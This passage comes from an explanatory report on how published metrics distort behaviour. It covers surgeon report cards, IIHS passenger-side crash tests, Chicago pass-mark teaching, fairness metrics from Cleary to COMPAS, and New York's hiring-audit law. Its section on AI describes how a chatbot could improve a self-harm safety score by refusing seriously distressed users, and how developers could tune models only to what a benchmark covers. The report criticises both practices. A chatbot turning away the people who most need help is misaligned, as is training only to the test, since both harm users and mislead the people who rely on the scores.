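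*Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a summary of work by Werner and her colleagues, describes their other suggestions. Report cards could include whether an operation was appropriate for the patient, or score how doctors provide care instead of how many patients die. Or only the doctors concerned could see the results, though patients could then no longer use them to compare surgeons.

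Adding more measures does not necessarily help the patients whom surgeons turn away. Cardiovascular Business, a trade outlet, described a later scheme that rated bypass surgery on 11 measures, including strokes, wound infections and kidney failure. These show more of what happens to patients who have the operation, but they still leave out anyone whom every surgeon has refused.

### One side of the car

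The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 nearly every model did well in its main frontal test, in which 40% of the vehicle's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in well-rated vehicles, so IIHS examined the crashes. Its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only a front corner. IIHS added a small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the vehicle's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor.

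IIHS crash-tested only the driver's side, because every vehicle on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side.

| Small SUV | Provisional passenger-side rating | Main difference from the driver's side |
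|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small enough to be normal test variation |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small enough to be normal test variation |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Structure pushed substantially further into the cabin |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Structure pushed in 10 inches further; the pillar that holds the door tore off |
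| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Structure pushed substantially further into the cabin |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Structure pushed in 13 inches further; the door opened |

Inspection would not have revealed all of this. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides with their bumper covers off, but IIHS thought it likely that the manufacturers had used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side.

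Some asymmetry has innocent causes, such as the extra bracing that holds the steering wheel and pedals. But when IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries where drivers sit on the right already ran that test on the right-hand side, so manufacturers that sold worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had previously tested only the driver's side. Two vehicles are little evidence, but it is hard to explain the RAV4's results by saying that Toyota cared less about passengers, because the car protected its passenger in the older test and failed to in the small-overlap test.

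IIHS compared the two sides of the same seven SUVs, not the passenger's side before and after the driver's test began, so its results don't show that passengers lost any protection. Passengers may have gained from the redesigns, but much less than drivers did. IIHS had also accepted this imbalance for a while. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that brought improvements to more vehicles sooner. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow metric, as long as the tester later widens it.

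IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable rating on it a condition of its top safety award for 2018. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side crash test* (2017) reports that none of the 13 cars in the first official round had a marginal or poor structure. Midsize cars are not directly comparable with the small SUVs tested in 2016, but a later round of small SUVs allows a closer comparison. Five of seven earned a good rating, up from one of seven in 2016, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

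Progress was uneven at first. FenderBender (2018) reported that six of eight midsize SUVs tested earned a good or acceptable passenger-side rating, but problems in the group included a structural collapse and an airbag that did not inflate. The Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. By 2023, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, and in 2024 IIHS merged the two tests into one rating. Of the three schemes, this is the clearest case of a wider measure including people whom a narrower one had left out.

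IIHS then found a similar gap in the back seat. It added rear passengers to its 40% test in 2022, long after manufacturers had learned to do well in the original version. In late 2023, three of four large pickups earned a poor rating in the updated test, according to IIHS's *News releases*.

Crash ratings can also be checked against deaths. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) calculated how often drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes died, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and other factors. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. For vehicles rated acceptable the figure was 11%, so the last step up to good made little measurable difference. The comparison covered all frontal crashes because the federal data don't identify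 small-overlap ones, and the effect in those may well be larger. Both researchers were testing their own institute's rating, and other differences between good and poor vehicles could explain part of the result. Even so, the result supports the rating. The study examined only drivers, so, like the original test, it leaves out passengers.

IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had not risen. This may overstate the tests' effect because it credits them with the whole rise, and manufacturers might have made some of the same improvements anyway.

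### Pass marks in Chicago

During the late 1980s and the 1990s, many American states rewarded and penalized schools based on pupils' test results. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended this approach to the whole country. A common measure was the number of pupils who reached a set standard, called proficiency.

Judging teachers by how many pupils pass rewards them most for helping pupils just below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a teacher has ten spare hours, and each hour of tutoring raises one pupil's score by a point. If the teacher spends two hours on each of five pupils who score 58, all five pass, and the pass rate in a class of 25 rises by 20 percentage points. Spending all ten hours on a pupil who scores 30, or on one who scores 85, leaves the pass rate unchanged. The class average rises by 0.4 points in all three cases.

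In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined how achievement in Chicago's public schools changed when the federal law took effect in 2002, and when the district introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. A 2007 version of the paper also found only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest pupils.

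The standard was stricter for some grades and years than for others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near the current standard. This counts against the explanation that weak pupils gained less simply because they are harder to teach. In a presentation of the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press account from one school: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also had to cross off those who would pass if tested the next day, and concentrate on the children who remained.

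ASCD, an association for educators, summarised the study as finding that the law probably did not help more than 25,000 black and Hispanic pupils in Chicago and may have harmed them. The first claim has better support, because the weakest pupils' scores failed to rise but did not fall. Losing teachers' time could still have harmed these pupils in ways the tests did not measure.

Moving the pass mark doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes which pupils are near it. A measure that credits every pupil's progress would remove the pass mark, but the Chicago comparison can't show how well that would work, because both schemes relied on a proficiency standard. Such a measure also wouldn't protect subjects that the tests omit, which is the danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A VoxEU column about the Chicago study describes it as ironic that reformers promoted test-based rewards as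 a business practice while economists were trying to explain why businesses rarely use such rewards.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can avoid difficult cases much as a surgeon can. Suppose a company publishes the share of its chatbot's conversations about self-harm that end in dangerous advice. It can lower this figure by having the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject with anyone who seems seriously distressed. The figure then leaves out those people, who may have most needed a good answer. Following every heart attack patient would correspond to following everyone who brings up self-harm, including those the chatbot turns away.

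Pass marks in AI safety tests could have a similar effect. Engineers who must reach a 95% refusal rate have most reason to work on requests the model already almost refuses. The remaining 5% may be the hardest, and if many of them are in one language, speakers of that language may see little improvement, like Chicago's weakest pupils.

The passenger-side tests suggest repeating a test under conditions where nobody has yet had a reason to do well. A tester could translate an English benchmark into Swahili, or spread each request over twenty messages. A large drop in the score would show that the developer had improved only what the benchmark covered, or that the improvement does not transfer by itself. Either finding would be useful to the people affected. This check is harder for a chatbot than for a car because the judge can fail along with the model, as *AfriGuard*'s trouble with blocked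 judgments shows.

The outcome data are much harder to reproduce for AI. Medicare recorded deaths and readmissions even for patients whom no surgeon had accepted, and Teoh and Monfort used police reports to count crashes that people survived. Most AI safety scores have no comparable record, because a company's chat logs end when the user stops typing. If a refusal rate rises from 90% to 99%, nobody can work out how much less likely anyone is to be hurt, as Teoh and Monfort did for crash ratings.

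Without such records, it is also hard to tell which test is missing. IIHS found the small-overlap problem by studying people who were killed or badly injured in vehicles that scored well. An AI tester who wants to do the same has to rely on incidents that people happened to report.

Comparison groups for chatbots are scarce too. New York could be compared with the other states, most of which did not publish report cards, but a chatbot often reaches many countries, and all its users get the new version at once. Developers could create a comparison group by releasing a change in some places before others, if they agreed in advance on which harms to count.

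The testers' incentives may differ as well. The insurers that fund IIHS pay claims when people are hurt, so they lose money if a highly rated car doesn't protect people. A developer that tests its own chatbot gains from a high score even if the score doesn't reflect real safety, unless the harm later drives away customers or leads to a lawsuit. Hiring software is a partial exception to the lack of records, because employers know whom they rejected and a bias audit can count them.

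## How fairness metrics shaped the debate on discrimination

Americans have argued since the 1960s over how to count the people a selection rule rejects. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by all but the smallest employers and by universities that took federal money. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions used broke the new law, and testing specialists responded with numerical definitions of fairness. Computer scientists reinvented several of these definitions about 40 years later and discovered, as the testing specialists had, that the definitions conflict.

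### Test fairness from 1966 to 1976

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the earlier work to Anne Cleary, who in 1966 published the first numerical measure of test bias. She asked whether a single formula for predicting college grades from test scores was consistently wrong for one group. If black students earned better grades than the formula predicted from their scores, the test would be underrating them. Cleary checked this at three colleges, where she had to work out students' race using information from an admissions office, a civil rights organisation's list and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias in the SAT, a widely used admissions test. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

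Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that discussions of this kind treated the grades as a perfect and unbiased measure. He also thought fairness depended on how an institution used a test. He defined fair selection as choosing people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. Others proposed further definitions within two years. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) illustrates the differences with a lender that has 60 applicants from an orange group, of whom 40 would repay a loan, and 40 from a blue group, of whom 20 would repay. The lender approves the 36 orange and 12 blue applicants its model predicts will repay. Of those approved, 28 orange and 8 blue applicants would actually repay.

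| Definition | What should be equal | Orange | Blue | How the lender could make them equal without changing its orange loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike (1971) | Approvals divided by the number who would repay | 0.90 | 0.60 | Approve 18 blue applicants |
| Nancy Cole (1973) | Share of those who would repay that the lender approves | 0.70 | 0.40 | Approve 14 of the 20 blue applicants who would repay |
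| Robert Linn (1973) | Share of approved applicants who would repay | 0.78 | 0.67 | Keep 12 blue approvals but choose better, so that 9 or 10 would repay |
| Equal selection rates | Share of all applicants that the lender approves | 0.60 | 0.30 | Approve 24 blue applicants, at least 4 of whom would not repay |

The blue group does worse on every line, but the remedies range from 12 to 24 blue approvals. Computer scientists now call Cole's definition *equality of opportunity* and Linn's *predictive parity*.

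In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions in a common notation. He proved that both can hold only if the test predicts perfectly or if success is unrelated to group. Thorndike's definition lies midway between Cleary's and another that Darlington considered, but he warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

Research on numerical definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject. Hutchinson and Mitchell find several reasons in the researchers' own writing. Linn pointed out that each definition contained value judgements that people needed to debate openly. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen thought the definitions obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for helping disadvantaged people. Cole concluded in 2001 that decades of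 research had produced no clear test of fairness, and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was. The work therefore ended without anyone showing that a particular definition was wrong.

When computer scientists took up fairness, their work lacked some insights from earlier research on testing. Thorndike, Cole and Linn judged a test together with its cutoff and its purpose, whereas later researchers often called a model fair or unfair without saying what it was for. Testing specialists also examine individual questions. They compare people of equal ability from different groups, and if one group gets a question wrong more often, they look for the cause and may drop the question. This method, *differential item functioning*, is still used in education, and Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning. They also think the field lost something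 when it stopped asking what makes a test unfair and started asking whether a test is fair. Researchers can answer the new question, at least on paper, by calculating a ratio, without looking for causes as the old question led them to do.

### The four-fifths rule

Two years after that journal issue, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Officials divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the *impact ratio*, and the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.76.

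The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely. The guidelines say that a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. But the threshold had consequences, because an employer whose procedure has adverse impact must carry out a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The same article describes the guidelines as the standard for employers, courts and enforcement agencies since 1978. The employer with a ratio of 0.76 can reach 0.80 by hiring two more women, which is probably cheaper than a study but doesn't show whether the test is any good.

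The 1970s definitions of fairness that depend on later success would all have been harder to use. To apply Cole's, an official would have to know which rejected applicants would have performed well, and no employer observes that. The impact ratio's great advantage was that anyone could calculate it from just the numbers of applicants and hires. It became the legal standard in a field that had just failed to agree on what fairness meant.

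Such a simple ratio can mislead, though. A firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and clears the threshold, even though it would employ 900 more women if it hired them at the men's rate. A shop that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6 and misses the threshold, but the difference could easily be chance. The result also depends on whether an official counts successes or failures. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, but women fail five times as often. Both rates also omit women who saw the job advertisement and decided not to apply, just as heart surgeons' results omit patients whom no surgeon would accept.

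Hutchinson and Mitchell report that in 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, ranking each candidate's test score only against others of the same ethnic group. An employer that took everyone above the 70th percentile would take the top 30% of each group, so the impact ratio would be 1 whatever the test measured. Thorndike's argument for separate cutoffs could justify this practice, so it was not necessarily a trick. Opponents saw it as discrimination against white candidates, and Congress banned it in 1991.

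The rule is now losing its federal backing. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In October, the EEOC submitted for review a final rule that would withdraw their interpretive parts, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The statute still allows people to sue over practices that fall more heavily on one group, so employers may keep calculating the ratio. The law firm Ogletree describes the calculation as a way to measure outcomes, not a theory of discrimination. New York City's law on hiring software also requires impact ratios.

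### The dispute over COMPAS

Fairness metrics reached a wide public through software used in courts. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, uses a questionnaire and other information to score from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the scores of more than 10,000 people there with whether police arrested them again within two years. It counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

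Overall, the predictions were about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

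Northpointe responded by looking only at the defendants whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk, and found that 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones were arrested again. The label therefore meant about the same thing for both groups, which is the definition of fairness Linn had described in 1973. ProPublica replied that the company was looking at the test from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified. Both descriptions are fair, because a judge needs to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to label them higher risk anyway.

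Differences in criminal history account for part of the gap that ProPublica found. Chouldechova (2017) analysed the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

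ProPublica also made a mistake when it assembled the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's dataset. The mistake hardly changes the rates at which COMPAS wrongly flagged or missed people, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it does affect the share of flagged people who reoffend, the measure Northpointe relied on.

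### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova proved that Northpointe's kind of equality makes ProPublica's kind impossible whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Three terms are needed. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom it flags anyway. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then:

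false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

In a hypothetical example, a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In group A, 50% of people reoffend, compared with 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flagged them | 390 | 312 |
| Reoffend, but the tool missed them | 210 | 168 |
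| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flagged them | 260 | 208 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The calculation does not refer to prejudice. Group A contains more reoffenders, so a tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group flags more people in group A. At equal precision, it also wrongly flags more people there. Group A has fewer people who do not reoffend, 600 against 720 in group B, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

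A designer can lower group A's false positive rate to 29% only by missing more of its reoffenders or by letting precision differ between the groups. If precision stays at 60%, the tool must miss 57% of group A's reoffenders, up from 35%. With the real Broward County data, Chouldechova found that the tool would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. If the miss rate stays at 35% in both groups instead, precision must rise to 69% in group A, and judges would have to interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's group. Chouldechova thought it might be best, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. She showed that even small differences in precision allow a fairly wide range of error rates, so her proof rules out exact equality on every measure but still permits many compromises.

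Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend to have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. Darlington had found much the same exceptions in 1971.

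Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to human judges as much as to software, because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at a score. So critics can always find a measure on which a risk score looks biased, unless it falls into one of the exceptions. But a seller can usually find one on which it looks fair. Neither proof gives a reason to prefer one measure over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation.

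### What a choice between rates leaves out

The proofs gave the dispute a clear question: which rate should a tool equalise? Reporters, lawyers and computer scientists could all discuss that using the same small table. Such a table does not cover several other questions about COMPAS.

One question is whether courts should use scores. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a halt to standardised testing, and in 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, demanded one wherever a test had not been corrected for cultural bias. Supporters of testing replied that interviews would let in more subjective bias. Supporters of COMPAS could reply similarly, and Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. Settling the question for Broward County, though, would require the error rates of its judges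 without the software, which a comparison of COMPAS's errors for black and white defendants doesn't provide.

Another is what the data record. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, notes that the crimes included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. An arrest can also be mistaken, and many offences never lead to one. According to FBI figures quoted by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups of the worked example actually reoffend, but that police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in group A and only two-thirds of those in group B. The records would then show reoffending rates of 50% and 40%, and this difference, which makes the fairness measures conflict, would come entirely from policing. Nobody knows how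 far this describes Broward County, but Chouldechova warned that such differences could make fairness assessments misleading.

The point about arrests was familiar in employment law. In its 2012 guidance on criminal records, the EEOC cautioned employers that an arrest alone does not establish that someone committed a crime. The agency withdrew the guidance in October 2026, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

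Error rates also treat a mistake as a mistake, whatever it costs. A person in jail awaiting trial can lose a job, a home or custody of a child. Chouldechova's paper contains a simple way to bring the cost in. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend:

average difference in sentence = extra time for a higher-risk label × difference in false positive rates

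If a high-risk label adds 12 months in jail, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. A programmer can reduce that gap by bringing the false positive rates closer together, with the trade-off described above. A legislature can halve it by cutting the extra time to six months, without changing the software. If the label led to an offer of drug treatment or housing instead of jail, a false positive might even benefit the defendant. Asking the tool's designer which rate to equalise treats the penalty as fixed.

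People outside the main comparison also got little attention. ProPublica's table of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 1,064 were neither black nor white. Chouldechova left this group out of her analysis. Women were in the data, but the dispute was about race. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men with one. By the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, this gap is a larger failure than any in the racial comparison. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

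Three critics made general arguments from gaps like these. Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that computer scientists define the problem too narrowly when they look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A judge, for example, may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. If a tool wrongly flagged 30% of each group, and judges detained nine in ten of the people it flagged in one group but six in ten in the other, the wrongful detention rates would be 27% and 18%, even though the tool passed its fairness test. They also object that fairness depends partly on procedure and the chance to contest a decision, which a formula for outcomes cannot express, and that the best answer may involve no software. In a passage quoted by Garg and colleagues, they warn that efforts to build fairness into algorithms may be "dangerously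 misguided" in the social setting where the algorithms are used.

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where Fairness Fails*, traces the limits of fairness metrics to American anti-discrimination law, whose habits she thinks the technical work copied. In both fields, she argues, people look for a particular culprit, such as a biased programmer or dataset. They examine race or sex one at a time and concentrate on disadvantage, so they seldom ask how others gained their advantages. They also consider only a short list of goods, such as jobs and loans, that an institution can hand out. The COMPAS dispute fits this description fairly well, since it neglected women. An analyst could still calculate a false positive rate for black women, so that part of her complaint is about habit. Her objection to treating fairness as a matter of handing out goods is harder to answer by adding another measurement.

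Narayanan (2022), a computer scientist who worked on fairness, argues in *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination* that researchers currently use numbers mostly in ways that justify the status quo. They assume there is no discrimination unless strong evidence shows otherwise. They look at one decision at one moment, though small disadvantages can add up over a life. They also adjust for factors that discrimination may have produced. For example, Chouldechova's adjustment for criminal history and other factors reduces the racial gap in the odds from 2.6 to 1.7. If police arrested black residents more readily, some of the gap that the adjustment removes is also due to discrimination. Narayanan wants researchers to keep using numbers but stop treating them as superior to other kinds of evidence.

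### Did the metrics narrow the debate?

The history of test fairness offers some evidence that questions like these lost ground as the metrics spread. Cleary and others began by looking for bias and its sources, but by 1976 the leading researchers were comparing formulas. Only the research community narrowed its focus in this way, and the wider argument continued elsewhere. People who wanted to stop testing altogether paid no attention to the formulas. The NAACP demanded a stop to testing in 1974, when the technical work was at its height, and courts heard many cases about unfair tests during the 1980s. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the researchers lost influence as a result, because their work drifted away from what politics and the law needed.

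Counts of modern papers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) read four years of papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people's experiences, and whether it named the groups that AI harms. They judged that most papers had commendable aims but treated the effects on marginalised groups only shallowly. This is good evidence of neglect at those conferences, but not of its cause. One of them had published Selbst and colleagues' critique in 2019, so it was not closed to such arguments.

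The available data may have shaped the debate as much as the metrics did. ProPublica publicly released its Broward County records, which contained scores, new arrests, race and criminal history, so other researchers could start work at once. They could use the records to calculate false positive rates, but not to find out how many people had lost their jobs while in jail. Even a researcher who cared deeply about detention would have found it easier to write about error rates.

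There is also good evidence that numbers widened the debate. Before ProPublica's investigation, the researcher Sarah Desmarais had looked for American studies of racial bias in risk scores and found no substantial body of work. "The data do not exist," she said. Attorney General Eric Holder had asked the federal sentencing commission to study the problem, but the commission told ProPublica it was not doing so. A defendant with a score of 8 could not have known that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, because the pattern is visible only across thousands of cases. Audits of facial-analysis software likewise found large gaps between groups that one person could not have seen from their own results.

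*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) defends algorithms on the grounds that they could make discrimination easier to detect than it has ever been. A manager who rejects an applicant can give a plausible reason, and may not even know the real one. With an algorithm, investigators can look at the outcome its designers chose for it to predict and the data they trained it on, then change an applicant's details and run it again. The argument is convincing about detection, but it depends on the law making firms keep the records and let investigators see them.

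Sylvester and Raff (2018), in *What About Applied Fairness?*, defend metrics on more practical grounds. They argue that most developers do not consider fairness at all, so any reasonable measure is an improvement, and a team that has adopted one may later adopt a better one. They think Northpointe made an honest effort and that the attacks on it could scare other firms away from the subject. This is a useful corrective to critics who compare a flawed metric with an ideal one. But their advice has a weakness that the impossibility results make serious. They would like software to choose the fairness measure automatically, for example by finding the one that a model can best satisfy for a fixed loss of accuracy. A firm that did this would end up with the definition its model could most easily satisfy, whether or not it protected the people most at risk.

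The strongest evidence against lasting agenda narrowing is a reversal by the Pretrial Justice Institute, which campaigns for bail reform in the United States. The institute had promoted risk tools as an alternative to jailing people who could not afford bail. In 2020 it announced that the tools could no longer be part of its solution, because they relied on data that reflected structural racism in policing and the courts. Four years after a dispute conducted largely in terms of error rates, it had returned to the questions of whether to use scores and what arrests measure. One case can't show how common such reversals were. It also doesn't show whether the argument over error rates delayed this reversal or helped bring it about by putting risk scores in the news.

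Proposed federal changes may soon show what happens when employers no longer have to collect much of the data used to measure discrimination. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the workforce reports that employers and other organisations file with it. Seyfarth, an employment law firm, says the proposal would eliminate the government's most comprehensive source of data on the demographics of American workforces. A separate EEOC plan would drop the guidelines' requirement to keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. The National Law Review article reports that together these changes could remove the main federal duty to collect such data about applicants, although some state and local requirements would remain. Investigators would then lose much of what Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein said they need. Rejected applicants could still sue, but it would be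 much harder for them to learn whether an employer had rejected people of their race, sex or ethnicity more often.

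## What happened when bias was audited and published

New York City has tried to give job applicants some of this information. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. Five years earlier, two researchers without any legal backing had published error rates for facial-analysis software from three named companies. Both attempts linked bias figures to organisations that the figures could harm, and other researchers later studied the results.

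### What employers in New York must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

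The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not require figures for age, disability or religion. A tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have a perfect ratio of 1 in every row of its report. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected all older applicants.

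Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women land in the top half. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of those are men, the women's impact ratio for getting an interview is 0.33.

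Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The city expected publicity to reduce bias, because applicants would avoid biased employers and employers would demand fairer software. But auditors must use the same formula as the federal four-fifths rule, which has a threshold of 0.8, so the city was asking employers to publish figures that could be used as evidence against them.

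Most employers lease their tools from a software company and may have too few applicants to calculate bias reliably. According to Wright and colleagues, the city's rules let an employer use an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, as long as its own data are included.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
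| Second employer | 200 of 400 | 210 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 250 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 0.96 |

A woman who applies to the first employer would find a ratio of 0.96 on its website, although the firm selects women at three-fifths of the rate for men. Nobody has falsified the figure, which pools data from both employers. Pooling makes sense for reducing chance error and judging the software itself, since the two employers may set different cutoffs or attract different applicants. But it is a poor way to judge an employer, and Local Law 144 holds employers responsible.

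The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that the published audits omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, and that most of the missing ones were for indigenous groups. A percentage is an odd cutoff for this purpose, because it can exclude groups that are easily large enough for a reliable ratio. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people.

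### A search for the published audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators at Cornell University look for bias audit reports and notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

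These figures are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. The sample came mainly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, which tend to offer professional jobs. It also drew on employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. And an employer might have posted nothing for quite different reasons:

- It did not use such a tool, or had never heard of the law.
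- It used a tool but had decided that the law did not apply.
- It was still looking for an auditor.
- It had an audit and was keeping it private.
- It had put the documents where nobody could find them, or sent its notices by email.

Only some of the employers that published nothing are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied. The 18 out of 391 employers that did publish therefore don't give us a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 had anything to publish.

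Much of the uncertainty comes from how the city defined the tools. Its rules cover software that "substantially" assists a decision, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers using identical software can disagree about whether they need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit report with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

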